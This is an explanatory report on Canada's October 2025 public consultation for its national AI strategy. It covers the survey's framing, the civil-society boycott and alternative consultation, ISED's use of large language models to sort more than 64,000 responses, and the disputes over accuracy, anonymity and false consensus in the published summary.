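# Canada's October 2025 public consultation on its AI strategy and how the answers were handled

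## How the consultation was set up and what it asked

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what should go into its next national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), posted 26 open questions online for the month. More than 11,300 people and organizations took part. ISED used large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, to sort the answers, and published a summary in February 2026. The government released the finished strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026.

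Canada already had an AI strategy when the new consultation was announced, and Global News noted that it was the first country to launch one. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy dates from 2017, was updated in 2022, and is best known for three research institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. According to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a note for ministers facing questions in Parliament, Ottawa had put about $742 million into the strategy, and the 2024 budget set aside another $2 billion for computing infrastructure.

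Canada had no AI law. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, died in January 2025 when prorogation ended the session of Parliament. That left a voluntary code of conduct from 2023 as the main federal instrument, according to the AI Governance Tracker. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, the law professor Teresa Scassa recalled that the government had also drawn considerable criticism for drafting AIDA with little consultation. People who had fought over AIDA were therefore going to scrutinize the next public consultation.

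Evan Solomon, who became Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in 2025, was responsible for that attempt. The digital-rights group OpenMedia (2025) listed his four stated priorities as growing the AI sector, encouraging adoption, promoting public trust and keeping Canadian sovereignty over AI.

### The launch and the Task Force

Solomon announced the consultation on 26 September 2025. In a conference speech that week, he had said, "We need to update and move quickly" (Medicine Hat News, 2025). The government gave both economic and geopolitical reasons for the hurry. It spoke of AI capabilities "emerging alongside profound geopolitical shifts" (Global Government Forum, *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*, 2025), and Solomon's launch statement promised a strategy that would help build "the strongest economy in the G7" (HRD, *Feedback wanted as Canada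 launches AI Strategy Task Force*, 2025).

The consultation, which the government called a "national sprint", had two tracks. The public could answer the survey from 1 to 31 October, while an appointed Task Force was to consult its own networks and report to the minister in November. Solomon said the new strategy would be ready by the end of the year, GX94 reported, but it came out about five months late.

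ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists 28 members, grouped under the same eight themes as the survey. Most come from companies, investment firms and universities. Scassa counted 26 at the launch, with only three assigned to safe AI and public trust, and found nobody with expertise in labour or the environment. She also doubted that the members, as private citizens talking to their contacts, would leave records that could be requested under the Access to Information Act. The list has since grown to include a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) and a Black law student, whom the government added after a large group of Black academics protested that the Task Force had no Black members.

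### How people took part

Finding the survey took some effort. The press release sent people to "Consulting Canadians" without a link, and Scassa pointed out that this is the name of a Statistics Canada site. The government probably meant "Consulting with Canadians", a different portal.

The survey first asked respondents in what capacity they were answering, whether they spoke for themselves or for an organization, and which sectors the organization belonged to. Every question was optional, and the instructions told people to choose those that matched their interests and expertise, according to the Federation of Ontario Public Libraries' guide, *Reference National Survey on AI* (2025). People could also email comments, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025). ISED later posted the survey responses,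 without names, on the federal open-data portal.

The format suited organizations with staff and a message to promote. In *Survey Questions and Key Messages* (2025), FOPL picked six questions for library directors to answer, recommended 200 to 300 words on each, and supplied an opening sentence to use every time. It told directors that an AI tool could help with the drafting but warned them not to use identical wording. There is nothing improper in this, and organized groups do it in most consultations, but it means that the number of similar answers doesn't show how many people reached the same view independently.

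### The 26 questions

ISED grouped the 26 questions under eight themes, which it called pillars. CCIA (2025), a Washington-based trade association for technology companies, reproduced all the questions in its submission, along with the bracketed prompts that followed all but one of them.

| Pillar | Questions | What ISED asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | Keeping and growing Canada's research edge; coordinating universities, industry, government and defence; keeping research competitive and ethical; attracting top talent |
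| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | Where adoption has most potential; barriers to it; how to measure success |
| Commercialization | 3 | Growing global companies under Canadian ownership; changes to business rules; linking research to business needs |
| Scaling champions and attracting investment | 4 | Producing more "industrial champions"; business incentives; keeping firms rooted in Canada; lessons from other countries |
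| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | Building trust while addressing risks; standards and regulation; engaging citizens and businesses |
| Education and skills | 3 | Skills for a digital economy; AI literacy; equal access to that literacy |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Gaps in computing, data and connectivity; fair access; how much computing capacity Canada needs under its own control |
| Security | 3 | Emerging security risks; cybersecurity; AI in national defence |

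Ten consecutive questions, from adoption through scaling, are based on the premise that Canada wants more AI and bigger AI companies. ISED asked about barriers to adoption so that government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake", and what supports would help Canadian champions "own the podium", a phrase borrowed from the country's Olympic program. Some of the infrastructure questions also have a built-in premise. Asking "How much sovereign AI compute capacity will we need" presupposes that Canada needs some.

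Fewer questions clearly invited respondents to raise concerns. The most direct was how Canada can "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present", with a prompt that mentioned "drivers of public and business mistrust". This wording made trust the goal and addressing the risks part of reaching it. Another question was which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" would make AI products trustworthy. The literacy question covered "AI's limitations and biases", and two of the security questions dealt with threats and safeguards.

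In a rough sort, 16 of the 26 questions ask how to get more of something (research, talent, adoption, investment, computing power, military use), seven mention ethics, risk, responsibility or the limits of the technology, and three concern skills and fair access. Another reader might classify two or three differently. The words "harm", "privacy", "copyright", "climate" and "rights" appear nowhere in the questions or the prompts. "Environment" appears once, in "business enabling environment". One prompt on infrastructure uses "derisking" twice, referring to investors' risk. Yet FOPL's *Reaching ALL Public Libraries* (2025) lists upholding individual rights among the consultation's stated aims.

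The consultation included no question about whether Canada should adopt AI at all or which uses it should refuse. The closest was a prompt in the research section about "where to compete, collaborate or defer".

Still, the survey used open text boxes, and respondents raised points the questions had not asked for. The Privacy Commissioner answered the question on barriers to adoption by citing polling in which 83% of Canadians were at least somewhat concerned about their privacy when using AI tools. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* left all three adoption questions blank and used the trust question to argue that Canada should be ready to prohibit or pause live remote biometric surveillance unless robust safeguards are in place. Objections also came from industry. When asked which gaps were stopping firms from building "sovereign infrastructure",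 CCIA replied that Canada's problem was access to affordable computing power and connectivity, and had little to do with sovereignty. The survey's premises favoured Canadian companies in particular rather than the technology industry in general.

### The deadline and the open letter

At the launch, Scassa complained mainly about the lack of time. She called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion" and told readers who wanted to be heard to start writing. After the results came out, she argued in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and individuals with full workloads at work or at home. She also noted that the government had expected the Task Force reports in November but did not publish them until early February, while the public got no extension.

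*Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, a letter from civil society, Indigenous and research communities, raised the same problem more politely. It commended the government for its "decisive action" but warned that speed alone would not define Canada's leadership in AI.

The sharpest attack came in an open letter to Solomon, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly and the Task Force, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025). Its signatories made three demands:

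1. Extend the deadline to 2 February 2026.
2. Reconstitute the Task Force so that it represents people more equitably and can confront the threats AI poses to them.
3. Rewrite the survey into a "more legitimate and unbiased consultation instrument".

They objected to the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing, and prioritization of business and economic interests" and declined to take part. They also described at length the harms they thought a strategy had to address, including discriminatory welfare and hiring algorithms, the water and energy use of data centres, pornographic deepfakes and the taking of Indigenous knowledge as training data.

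The published copy of the letter is dated 6 November 2025, six days after the survey closed, even though it demands an extension. The organizers have since dated the letter to October, so an earlier version may have gone out while the survey was still open. The November copy lists 41 organizations and 123 individuals, 164 in all, which fits the "over 160" that the organizers cited in January 2026. By 30 March 2026, they put the figure at 275.

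The signatories had a strong case that the survey's language was leading in its framing and priorities. Sixteen questions were about getting more AI and none were about whether to have it, and the wording included almost none of the harms on the signatories' own list. The charge is weaker if it means that the survey could only produce the answer the government wanted. The questions were open-ended, so respondents could reject a loaded premise in a way that multiple choice would not have allowed, and ISED's own summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), records "strong skepticism toward generative AI" from many respondents. The framing probably made objecting more work, because someone worried about copyright or water had to raise the subject unprompted and then decide whether it belonged under "barriers to adoption" or "infrastructure gaps".

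The boycott left some of the people most likely to object out of the official record. OpenMedia refused to answer what it called "biased questions" but sent the minister its own recommendations on 5 November, drawing on 3,020 responses to a survey of its community that August. Asked about Solomon's four priorities, 81% of those respondents backed Canadian sovereignty over AI and 10% backed encouraging adoption. Because OpenMedia was polling its own supporters, the results are weak evidence of what Canadians in general think, but they give an idea of the views missing from the consultation because of the boycott.

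The government kept the 31 October deadline. The organizers mentioned no reply from ministers to the three demands in their January launch release or their March email to the government, and Scassa noted that ISED's summary did not mention the controversy. In hindsight, the case for the rush looks weak. ISED published the summary on 2 February 2026, the day until which the signatories had wanted the survey to stay open, and the strategy took another four months. A longer consultation would have delayed the summary but might not have delayed the strategy.

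### The People's Consultation

In January 2026 the signatories launched their own consultation, as they had promised, and called it the People's Consultation on AI. *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI Today* (2026), the launch release published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), invited people to say "whether–and how–AI should be adopted and governed in Canada", the question ISED had left out. By then the organizers also objected that AI "rather than public officials" was assessing the answers to the government's survey.

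The People's Consultation on AI accepted almost any kind of submission, from notes on a neighbourhood discussion to long expert analyses (Carolino, 2026, *People's Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*). Participants could use guides written for different levels of familiarity with AI, and the suggested questions were optional. The project had broad support, which overlapped slightly with the official process, as CUPE's national president endorsed the project while one of the union's researchers sat on the Task Force.

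This consultation also ran late. The open letter had promised public submissions by 2 February 2026, but the organizers set a deadline of 15 March and then extended it to 23 March. On 30 March Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, emailed the full package to Prime Minister Mark Carney, Joly and Solomon, with copies to three other ministers, several parliamentary committees and the Treasury Board's AI team. She wrote that these views had been missing from the October sprint partly because of protest and partly because of "lack of capacity", which supports Scassa's point about who can meet a one-month deadline. She also asked for an acknowledgement, if possible.

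The submissions came from organizations, individuals and 12 "micro-consultations", several of them community discussions. In *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, a message to fellow members of one of those 12 groups, Marita (2026) reported after a quick browse that many submissions raised similar issues: governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. ISED's questions did not mention the last three.

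The submission from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG, 2026) called for an AI law grounded in human rights, with an independent regulator and no exemption for national security agencies. Its proposed bans included social scoring, emotion detection in workplaces and schools, real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and AI decisions about immigration status or social benefits. It also recommended that neither the AI minister nor the industry ministry lead any future consultation on AI.

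Ministers received the package eight weeks after ISED published its summary and about nine weeks before the government released AI for All.

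## Who answered, and how the department used AI to read the answers

Despite the boycott, the official consultation was the largest in ISED's history. ISED counted over 64,600 responses from about 11,300 participants. It also received close to 300 policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not follow its questions. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the minister, mentions parallel talks with provinces and territories, national Indigenous organizations, and privacy, human rights, disability and inclusion groups.

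If everyone had answered all 26 questions, ISED would have had about 294,000 responses. It received 22% of that number, an average of 5.7 answers per participant and about 2,500 per question. So when someone cites 11,300 participants in support of a finding, far fewer people probably answered the relevant question. ISED's summary does not give the number of answers to each question.

### Who took part

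About 83% of participants answered as individuals and 17% on behalf of an organization. When ISED asked participants to describe themselves, 52% chose "interested Canadians", 19% were Canadian business representatives and 13% were academics or researchers. Governments and regulators made up 4%, industry associations 3%, and privacy advocates and legal professionals 2%.

Almost 6% chose "other", where ISED grouped members of civil society with software developers, engineers, artists, writers, educators and librarians, so the summary doesn't show how many civil society groups took part despite the boycott. More people called themselves business representatives than said they were answering for any organization, presumably because some of them own or work for a business and were giving their own opinion.

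Only 1,860 participants named a sector. ISED described them as people who had indicated the sector they work in, but the question was about the respondent's organization, and 1,860 is close to 17% of 11,300. The sector table therefore probably covers organizations and leaves out most individuals. Respondents could evidently choose several sectors, because the counts add up to 2,773 and the percentages to 149%, although ISED's table gives the total as 100%.

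The largest group was information technology, with 645 respondents (35%). On its web page about the results, ISED put the 35% directly after a statement that more than 11,000 Canadians had shared their ideas, so a reader could easily conclude that almost 4,000 people from the technology sector took part.

Coverage is better for age and location, though still poor. The age question drew answers from 3,146 participants (28%), 245 of whom chose "I prefer not to say". People aged 25 to 54 gave 72% of the answers, and only 120 respondents were under 25.

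A similar number, 3,132, gave their organization's location. Ontario had 39%, British Columbia 20.6%, Alberta 7.8% and Quebec 7.6%, or roughly 240 people. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population, so its share was about a third of what one would expect. Quebecers may have taken part in larger numbers and skipped this question more often, but the summary gives no evidence of this. The listed shares omit Nunavut and add up to only about 87%, and ISED did not explain the remainder. The Quebec figure also matters for the analysis because most answers in French would have come from there, and ISED did not report how many answers it received in French.

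### The dispute over anonymous answers

On 3 December 2025 Solomon appeared before the House of Commons science committee. Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois MP, cited reporting in *La Presse* that people could answer the survey anonymously. He asked how Canadians could trust a strategy that unidentified, possibly foreign, participants might have influenced.

Solomon said the department would publish all 11,300 submissions and that the process was entirely transparent, according to the French transcript, the Comité permanent de la science et de la recherche's *Témoignages* (2025). Blanchette-Joncas asked him several times to answer yes or no on whether the names would be published too. Solomon pointed to the public list of Task Force members and said he did not know the name of everyone who had made a submission. His associate deputy minister seemed ready to answer when time ran out.

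In *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025), Global News reported that Solomon had promised to release a list of commenters along with the strategy. He made no such promise in his exchange with Blanchette-Joncas, and the dataset ISED posted in February has no names.

Luc Thériault, another Bloc MP, raised a different worry when Solomon came before the ethics committee in early 2026. He said that because ISED had accepted anonymous responses, people could have flooded the consultation with AI-generated ones, and nobody could be sure that real people had written what the department analyzed. Solomon called the feedback "genuine", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, but did not describe any check for automated or duplicate submissions. Asked how many of the open letter's signatories he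 had met, he said he did not know who they were.

Neither MP gave evidence in these exchanges that flooding or foreign interference had happened. About 60 people, around 2% of those who gave a location, said they were outside Canada, but anyone trying to interfere would be unlikely to say so. Publishing names would not have helped much unless ISED had also verified them.

A more practical safeguard is to search for near-identical texts. ISED wrote that its models "clean" the survey responses, but did not say whether this included removing duplicates. Even a good search would miss many reworded messages. The Ontario library federation had told its directors to avoid identical wording, and anyone with a chatbot can rephrase one message a thousand times.

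The damage a flood of submissions could do depends on how ISED used the number of responses. If the department was collecting arguments, repeated copies of the same argument add nothing. But ISED also described some concerns as "widespread" and attributed some views to "many" respondents, and those descriptions depend on how many people wrote in.

### From raw text to themes

ISED explained its method in two places, eleven pages apart. This led Scassa, discussing the later explanation, to call the language models unspecified, although ISED had named all four near the beginning. Neither explanation gives the full order of the work, but the main steps are clear enough.

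On 11 December Solomon said that an AI platform developed inside government was translating and summarizing the comments, as Karadeglija (2025) reported in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*. ISED did not mention translation in its own account, so it is unclear whether the models sorted French answers in the original or in English. A mistranslated answer could go into the wrong category even if the sorting worked perfectly.

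ISED also ran the responses through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that looks for keywords and topics in open-ended answers and estimates whether the writer sounds positive or negative. This kind of software is useful for a quick overview, but it's less reliable when the same paragraph expresses mixed views, such as liking AI in medicine and hating it in policing.

ISED did the main work with a sequence of automated steps that it built itself and called a classification pipeline. The pipeline used four large language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses, identified common themes and sorted the responses into a taxonomy of themes and subthemes. An answer about apps that collect children's data, for example, might go under "privacy" and then "children". The department also classified each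 response by question, pillar and sentiment.

ISED said that people checked the results "at several stages" and "validated and refined" the AI's analyses. It also consulted outside Canadian research experts, whom it did not name. They suggested a way to include the Task Force reports in the analysis to help find "meaningful minority opinions". Looking for these was sensible, because a system that searches for common themes tends to miss a point that only three people made, however good it is. ISED did not explain how the search for minority opinions worked or what it found.

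Finally, ISED used the pipeline's output to write the summary, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly", but did not mark which parts. The English edition prints the paragraph disclosing this twice in a row, with slightly different wording, a harmless mistake in the part of the document meant to reassure readers about human review. The French edition, ISDE's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), prints it once.

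The Task Force reports went through the same process. Solomon told the ethics committee that he and his team had also read those reports personally, but he did not say the same about the public's answers. Other governments have kept people more involved. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, describes a project in which AI tools helped officials review and summarize consultation responses, and people read and checked every response.

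### What the 90% figure means

ISED wrote that manual review ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". An intent is roughly the point a person is making, such as asking for a tax credit or objecting to facial recognition. This most naturally means that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses in the right category, so up to about 6,460 of the 64,600 could be in the wrong one.

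It may not mean that, because ISED did not say what it counted. Suppose one response asks for a tax credit and objects to facial recognition. If the pipeline identifies only the tax credit, a reviewer could score the result as a success, a failure or a partial success.

The size of the sample matters too. If reviewers checked 100 random responses and found 90 sorted correctly, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. With 1,000 responses and the same accuracy, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%. The test could also have been strict or lenient. Reviewers who label the answers themselves and then compare their labels with the pipeline's will usually find more errors than reviewers who only judge whether the pipeline's label seems reasonable.

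A good average can also hide bad results for a small group. To use invented numbers, if 5% of the responses were in French and the pipeline misfiled 40% of them but only 8% of the English ones, the overall success rate would still be just over 90%. The real error rate for French may have been fine, but outsiders can't tell because ISED published no error rates by language or type of respondent.

For a first sort of this much text, 90% is respectable, since two people sorting the same answers by hand would also disagree about some of them. The bigger problem is that a summary can still misrepresent the answers even when they have been sorted accurately.

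In an invented example, ten people comment on AI tutors in schools. Six want to keep the tutors out of classrooms, three want them in every school, and one wants to train teachers first. The pipeline correctly files all ten answers under "education" and "AI tutors", but the summary reads, "Respondents urged a careful rollout of AI tutors, supported by teacher training." This misrepresents the six people who opposed any rollout. Sentiment labels could reveal the problem, but only if whoever wrote the summary checked them and reported the split.

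ISED's 90% concerns the sorting. It gave no comparable figure for the summarizing, even though it used some of the pipeline's text directly.

### The objections

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, accepted that automation has a role in consultations of this size but argued that ISED had disclosed too little for anyone to trust the result. The missing information included the prompts (the instructions given to the models), the criteria and thresholds for classifying a response, and the procedures for human review. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* noted similar gaps. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the AI classification was weighted, a spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but did not comment on the weighting.

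Attard-Frost also asked why ISED needed four models. ISED may have had good reasons, but it did not explain how it divided the work among them, and the pipeline's reliability depends a good deal on that. If all four labelled the same response, ISED could have sent disagreements to a human reviewer. This would catch some errors, though models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. If each model handled a different stage, an early error would carry through the later stages until a person checked the results.

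Attard-Frost wrote that participants could not opt out of having language models process their answers, and that ISED did not specify whether it had screened the answers for personal information, used them to train any model or sent them abroad. Solomon told the ethics committee that the work took place "inside government and on a government system". This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer these three models for public download, so the government's system presumably reached them through a cloud service, and ISED did not identify the service or the country where it processed the data.

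Jonathan Roberge, a professor at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique in Quebec, objected to using AI for this job at all because of the biases it brings. In remarks that Thériault read out at the ethics committee, Roberge compared having AI write a report on AI to "a dog chewing its own tail". The quotation includes no example of a bias. A language model has no obvious stake in AI policy, but the companies that make the models do, so it's reasonable to ask whether a model trained by an AI company softens criticism of AI companies.

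Cohere's involvement makes the question more awkward, because its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the Task Force, and ISED used the same set of models, including Cohere's, to analyze the Task Force's reports. The government had also invested $240 million in the company, as opposition MPs reminded Solomon at the science committee and again at the ethics committee. None of this is evidence that the model favoured anyone. ISED reported no test for favouritism, though it could have run one with fairly little effort by having people summarize a few hundred critical and supportive answers and comparing their summaries with the models'.

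Scassa was less concerned about the use of AI than about the deadline. She told Karadeglija that she would have been surprised if the government had not used it, and that finding themes, detecting letter-writing campaigns and measuring sentiment were "perfectly valid" uses. But she worried that a system might miss nuances because of how people express themselves, and might treat a polished industry submission differently from a passionate one by someone afraid of losing a job. A professional brief usually states its recommendation in a sentence that is easy to extract, while an angry story about a lost illustration contract may imply an equally definite policy demand without stating it.

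After the summary came out, Scassa gave ISED credit for admitting that it had used AI, since she thought other departments had almost certainly used it on consultations without saying so. She also warned that describing a technological process can create a misleading impression of objectivity and scientific rigour. ISED had made the strong claim that its reporting was "thorough, unbiased" without publishing the test results.

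### The government's replies

Solomon defended the use of AI mainly on grounds of speed. He told the ethics committee that going through the submissions would have taken eight to ten months without AI and took eight days with it. The eight days presumably cover only the automated processing, since the platform was still translating and summarizing comments on 11 December, 41 days after the survey closed, and the summary came out on 2 February. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* attributed the strategy's delay into 2026 to the need to absorb the submissions.

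Reading every response by hand was also feasible, though it would have taken much longer than eight days. At five minutes per response, ten people working full time would have needed a little over 14 weeks, and about 13 weeks passed between the end of the survey and the summary. Translation and writing would have taken more time, and ISED would have had to find the ten people.

His other defence was that people had remained in charge. He told the committee that the AI summaries were "not determinative" and that "real humans engaged". Officials could go back to the original responses, and anyone can now read them online. But most readers, including ministers, will read a short summary before they read the 64,600 responses, and the models helped write that summary.

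Solomon and ISED also said that the work complied with the rules of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government is run. ISED said the project conformed to the Treasury Board Secretariat's "guidance on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in government". Scassa took this to mean the guide on generative AI, under which public servants should use these tools in ways that are fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. Those principles are sound but general, and a department can follow them without reaching any particular level of accuracy. ISED did not explain how it had applied them.

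The Treasury Board also has a binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires departments to publish an impact assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A tool for summarizing a consultation probably falls outside it.

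## What the published summary said, and how it compares with the answers

On 2 February 2026 ISED released its 19-page summary, the 32 Task Force reports and a spreadsheet of the public's answers. Readers could now check the summary against its sources, and several tried. The part on the Task Force was fairly easy to check, since the reports total 348 pages. The part on the public's answers was much harder, because it meant working through 64,600 pieces of free text.

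### When the answers became public

Accounts differ on whether ISED released the public's answers that day. Solomon appeared before the Standing Committee on Science and Research that afternoon, and Blanchette-Joncas asked him when the submissions would be available. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), Solomon replied that the Task Force reports and "the summaries of the 11,000 interventions" were online. Blanchette-Joncas then asked whether the submissions themselves were online for anyone to look at, and Solomon said yes.

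At about 4:15 p.m. Blanchette-Joncas told Solomon that he had just checked and found only a summary. Solomon replied that he had spoken of summaries. He had done so in his first answer but not in his second, and in December he had promised the committee all 11,300 submissions. An hour later Taleeb Noormohamed, a Liberal MP, said he was "just getting a message that all of it is now online".

ISED (2026) dated the dataset's portal record 2 February, according to a copy on another open-data site, but the record doesn't give a time of day. The spreadsheet either went up between the two MPs' remarks or was already on the open-data portal while Blanchette-Joncas was looking at the department's own site.

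Two days later, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) wrote in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government had posted the experts' reports, "unlike the public survey responses". He was almost certainly mistaken, or had written the passage before the government posted them. Scassa found the raw data on the portal and praised ISED for publishing it immediately, and BetaKit later analyzed it.

The spreadsheet has no names, which did not satisfy Blanchette-Joncas. He moved that the department hand over a complete list of participants and every submission in full. Noormohamed wanted to limit the motion to what an access-to-information request would yield. The committee adopted an order on 12 February, but ISED officials later estimated that producing the documents would cost between $1.19 million and $1.33 million. On 28 May the committee cut the order down to a list of participants' names,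 job titles and employers, according to the House of Commons' *SRSR Committee Meeting*. It gave the department seven days, until 4 June, the day the government released AI for All.

Attard-Frost had the opposite worry, that readers could identify some participants. ISED had removed the names but left in demographic data, descriptions of jobs and employers, and personal anecdotes. ISED's figures imply only about five participants from Yukon and two from the Northwest Territories, and only four participants gave their age as under 18. Anyone who knows that a colleague in Yellowknife filled out the survey could probably find that colleague's answers. The list the MPs ordered would make this easier if it became public, because readers could match the job descriptions in the spreadsheet to names.

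### What ISED reported

ISED summarized the public's answers under the same eight pillars as the survey.

| Pillar | What respondents wanted | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | Competitive pay, scholarships and immigration reform; domestic computing power; labs to test ethical frameworks | Short-term hype; environmental sustainability; protection of data and workers |
| Adoption | Real uses instead of pilot projects; tax incentives; safeguards in health care | Premature deployment; overhyped generative AI; environmental harm; privacy; job losses |
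| Commercialization | Canadian ownership of intellectual property and data; grants and tax credits; government as an early customer | Foreign dominance; an AI bubble; environmental impact; exploitation of creative industries |
| Scaling and investment | A sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm; mentorship; government procurement | An AI bubble; chasing global dominance ahead of education and social safety nets |
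| Safe AI and public trust | Certification based on risk; independent audits; disclosure of AI use; penalties for breaking the rules | Bias; privacy breaches; job losses; environmental footprint; generative AI |
| Education and skills | AI in school and post-secondary curricula; short credentials; a national literacy strategy | Job losses; environmental harm; depending on AI to think |
| Infrastructure | Canadian-controlled computing facilities; public–private partnerships | Reliance on foreign providers; energy and water use in data centres |
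| Security | AI for cybersecurity and defence; strict liability laws; human control over AI systems | Misuse in sensitive sectors; misinformation; weak points in critical infrastructure |

Strict liability means a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove the company was careless. This is a much tougher demand than certification or an audit, and it's a little surprising to find it under security.

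The environment comes up in the summary under every pillar except security. ISED's questions and prompts had not mentioned it, so respondents raised it themselves when asked about talent, business growth and schools. Under scaling, which covered how to build bigger companies, ISED wrote that "skepticism runs deep" and that many respondents warned of a bubble.

ISED put some of the strongest objections in a separate passage on overall considerations. Canadians and Indigenous communities feared losing control over creative works, and respondents called for fair compensation and "opt-in consent", which means a company must get permission before using a work. Others said marginalized groups are under-represented in AI, which leads to biased systems, and asked for transparent audits and funding tied to equity. In the same passage, ISED acknowledged that people were "divided between optimism for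 AI's potential and skepticism about its risks".

ISED's summary of the nearly 300 papers and letters that did not follow its questions is incomplete. It lists five kinds of sender but covers only what businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organizations sent, leaving out private individuals and academics.

The summary gives no numbers for any of its findings. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent and that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread". BetaKit pointed out in February that readers could not tell who held these views or how many people did. ISED's caveat that it was "not relaying a granular view of the consultations themselves" is fair, but it appears on page 15.

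Without counts, reporters interpreted the summary differently, and its text gave ample support to both interpretations below. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) described the results as showing "deep skepticism" of the technology. BetaKit wrote that the takeaways echoed much of what Solomon and Prime Minister Carney had already advocated.

### BetaKit's keyword count

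In April 2026 BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. It took four themes from ISED's summary and used Sketch Engine, a tool for analyzing large collections of text, to find terms respondents commonly used. Its staff turned the terms into a keyword list for each theme, and a short program searched the submissions for those keywords.

Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about AI harms in 34.6%. Economic growth was the most common of the four themes (35%), followed by ethical harms (32%), environmental harms (27%) and productivity (21%). The most common word family was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically", ahead of "sector", "industry" and "investment".

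BetaKit did not explain how the 34.6% for harms in general relates to the 32% for ethical harms. If the higher figure covers ethical and environmental harms together, about nine in ten of the entries that mentioned the environment would also have to mention ethics, which seems too many. Growth leads harms by less than four percentage points on either figure.

BetaKit did not define an "entry" either. It probably means an answer to a single question. If it meant a participant, only about a third of participants would have mentioned economic growth, which is hard to believe because they wrote almost six answers each on average and the survey had repeated questions about it. If an entry is a single answer, an organization that answered all 26 questions counts 26 times as much as a person who answered one.

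The bigger limitation is that keywords show which subjects people mentioned, but not what they thought of them. A founder who wrote "ethics reviews are strangling startups" would count toward ethical harms, and an illustrator who wrote "this will bring no economic growth" would count toward growth. People also tend to repeat the words in a question. ISED had asked about investment, industry, "ethically grounded" research and the risks of AI, so some of these words would have turned up whatever people believed.

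This should affect the environmental figure less, since ISED had not raised the subject. But the 27% could still be somewhat inflated, because "environment" also occurs in phrases like "business environment" and BetaKit published only examples of its keywords.

ISED listed its major themes in the order of the survey, not by importance. BetaKit was therefore wrong to infer, partly from AI adoption's second place on the list, that productivity might matter less to Canadians than ISED had implied.

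The count is still useful because it shows that words about ethical harms came up almost as often as words about growth, even though most of ISED's questions were about getting more AI. This fits ISED's statement that people were divided, and makes it hard to describe the answers as a general call to speed up. The minister's office referred BetaKit to the published files and said the government was continuing to strengthen engagement with under-represented groups and regions.

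### The charge of false consensus

Geist made the best-known criticism of the summary. He uploaded the 32 Task Force reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked each to identify the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with ISED's account of the same reports. He concluded that ISED had softened blunt advice into "government-speak" and created "an illusion of consensus".

Geist wrote that the experts saw Canada as good at research and bad at execution, and argued that its slowness is already hurting it. ISED presented eight parallel priorities with few trade-offs. Some experts thought grants had become counterproductive because they shield companies from the market without bringing them customers. Geist considered the difference on regulation the most important. The experts agreed that trust is essential but disagreed on what to do about it. Some wanted rules quickly,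 while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. Geist wrote that ISED presented trust as a settled objective.

He asked two chatbots for disagreements, which is a weak method because a chatbot asked for disagreements will usually find some. But a reporter who read all 348 pages of the reports for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* found the same split. Daniel Debow, the chair of Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and no revival of AIDA. Mary Wells, the dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, proposed an independent regulator and "red lines" for the riskiest uses, while the law student Doyin Adeyemi asked for "no go areas" modelled on the European Union's AI Act. ISED reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks, and left out the dispute.

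The reporter's notes also support Geist on grants. James Neufeld of the company Samdesk complained that grants often tie up talent in "zombie" companies, whereas ISED listed them among the tools the experts favoured. But Geist went too far when he wrote that ISED didn't engage with government purchasing. ISED reported that experts wanted the government to act as an anchor customer and criticized "risk-averse purchasing behaviours".

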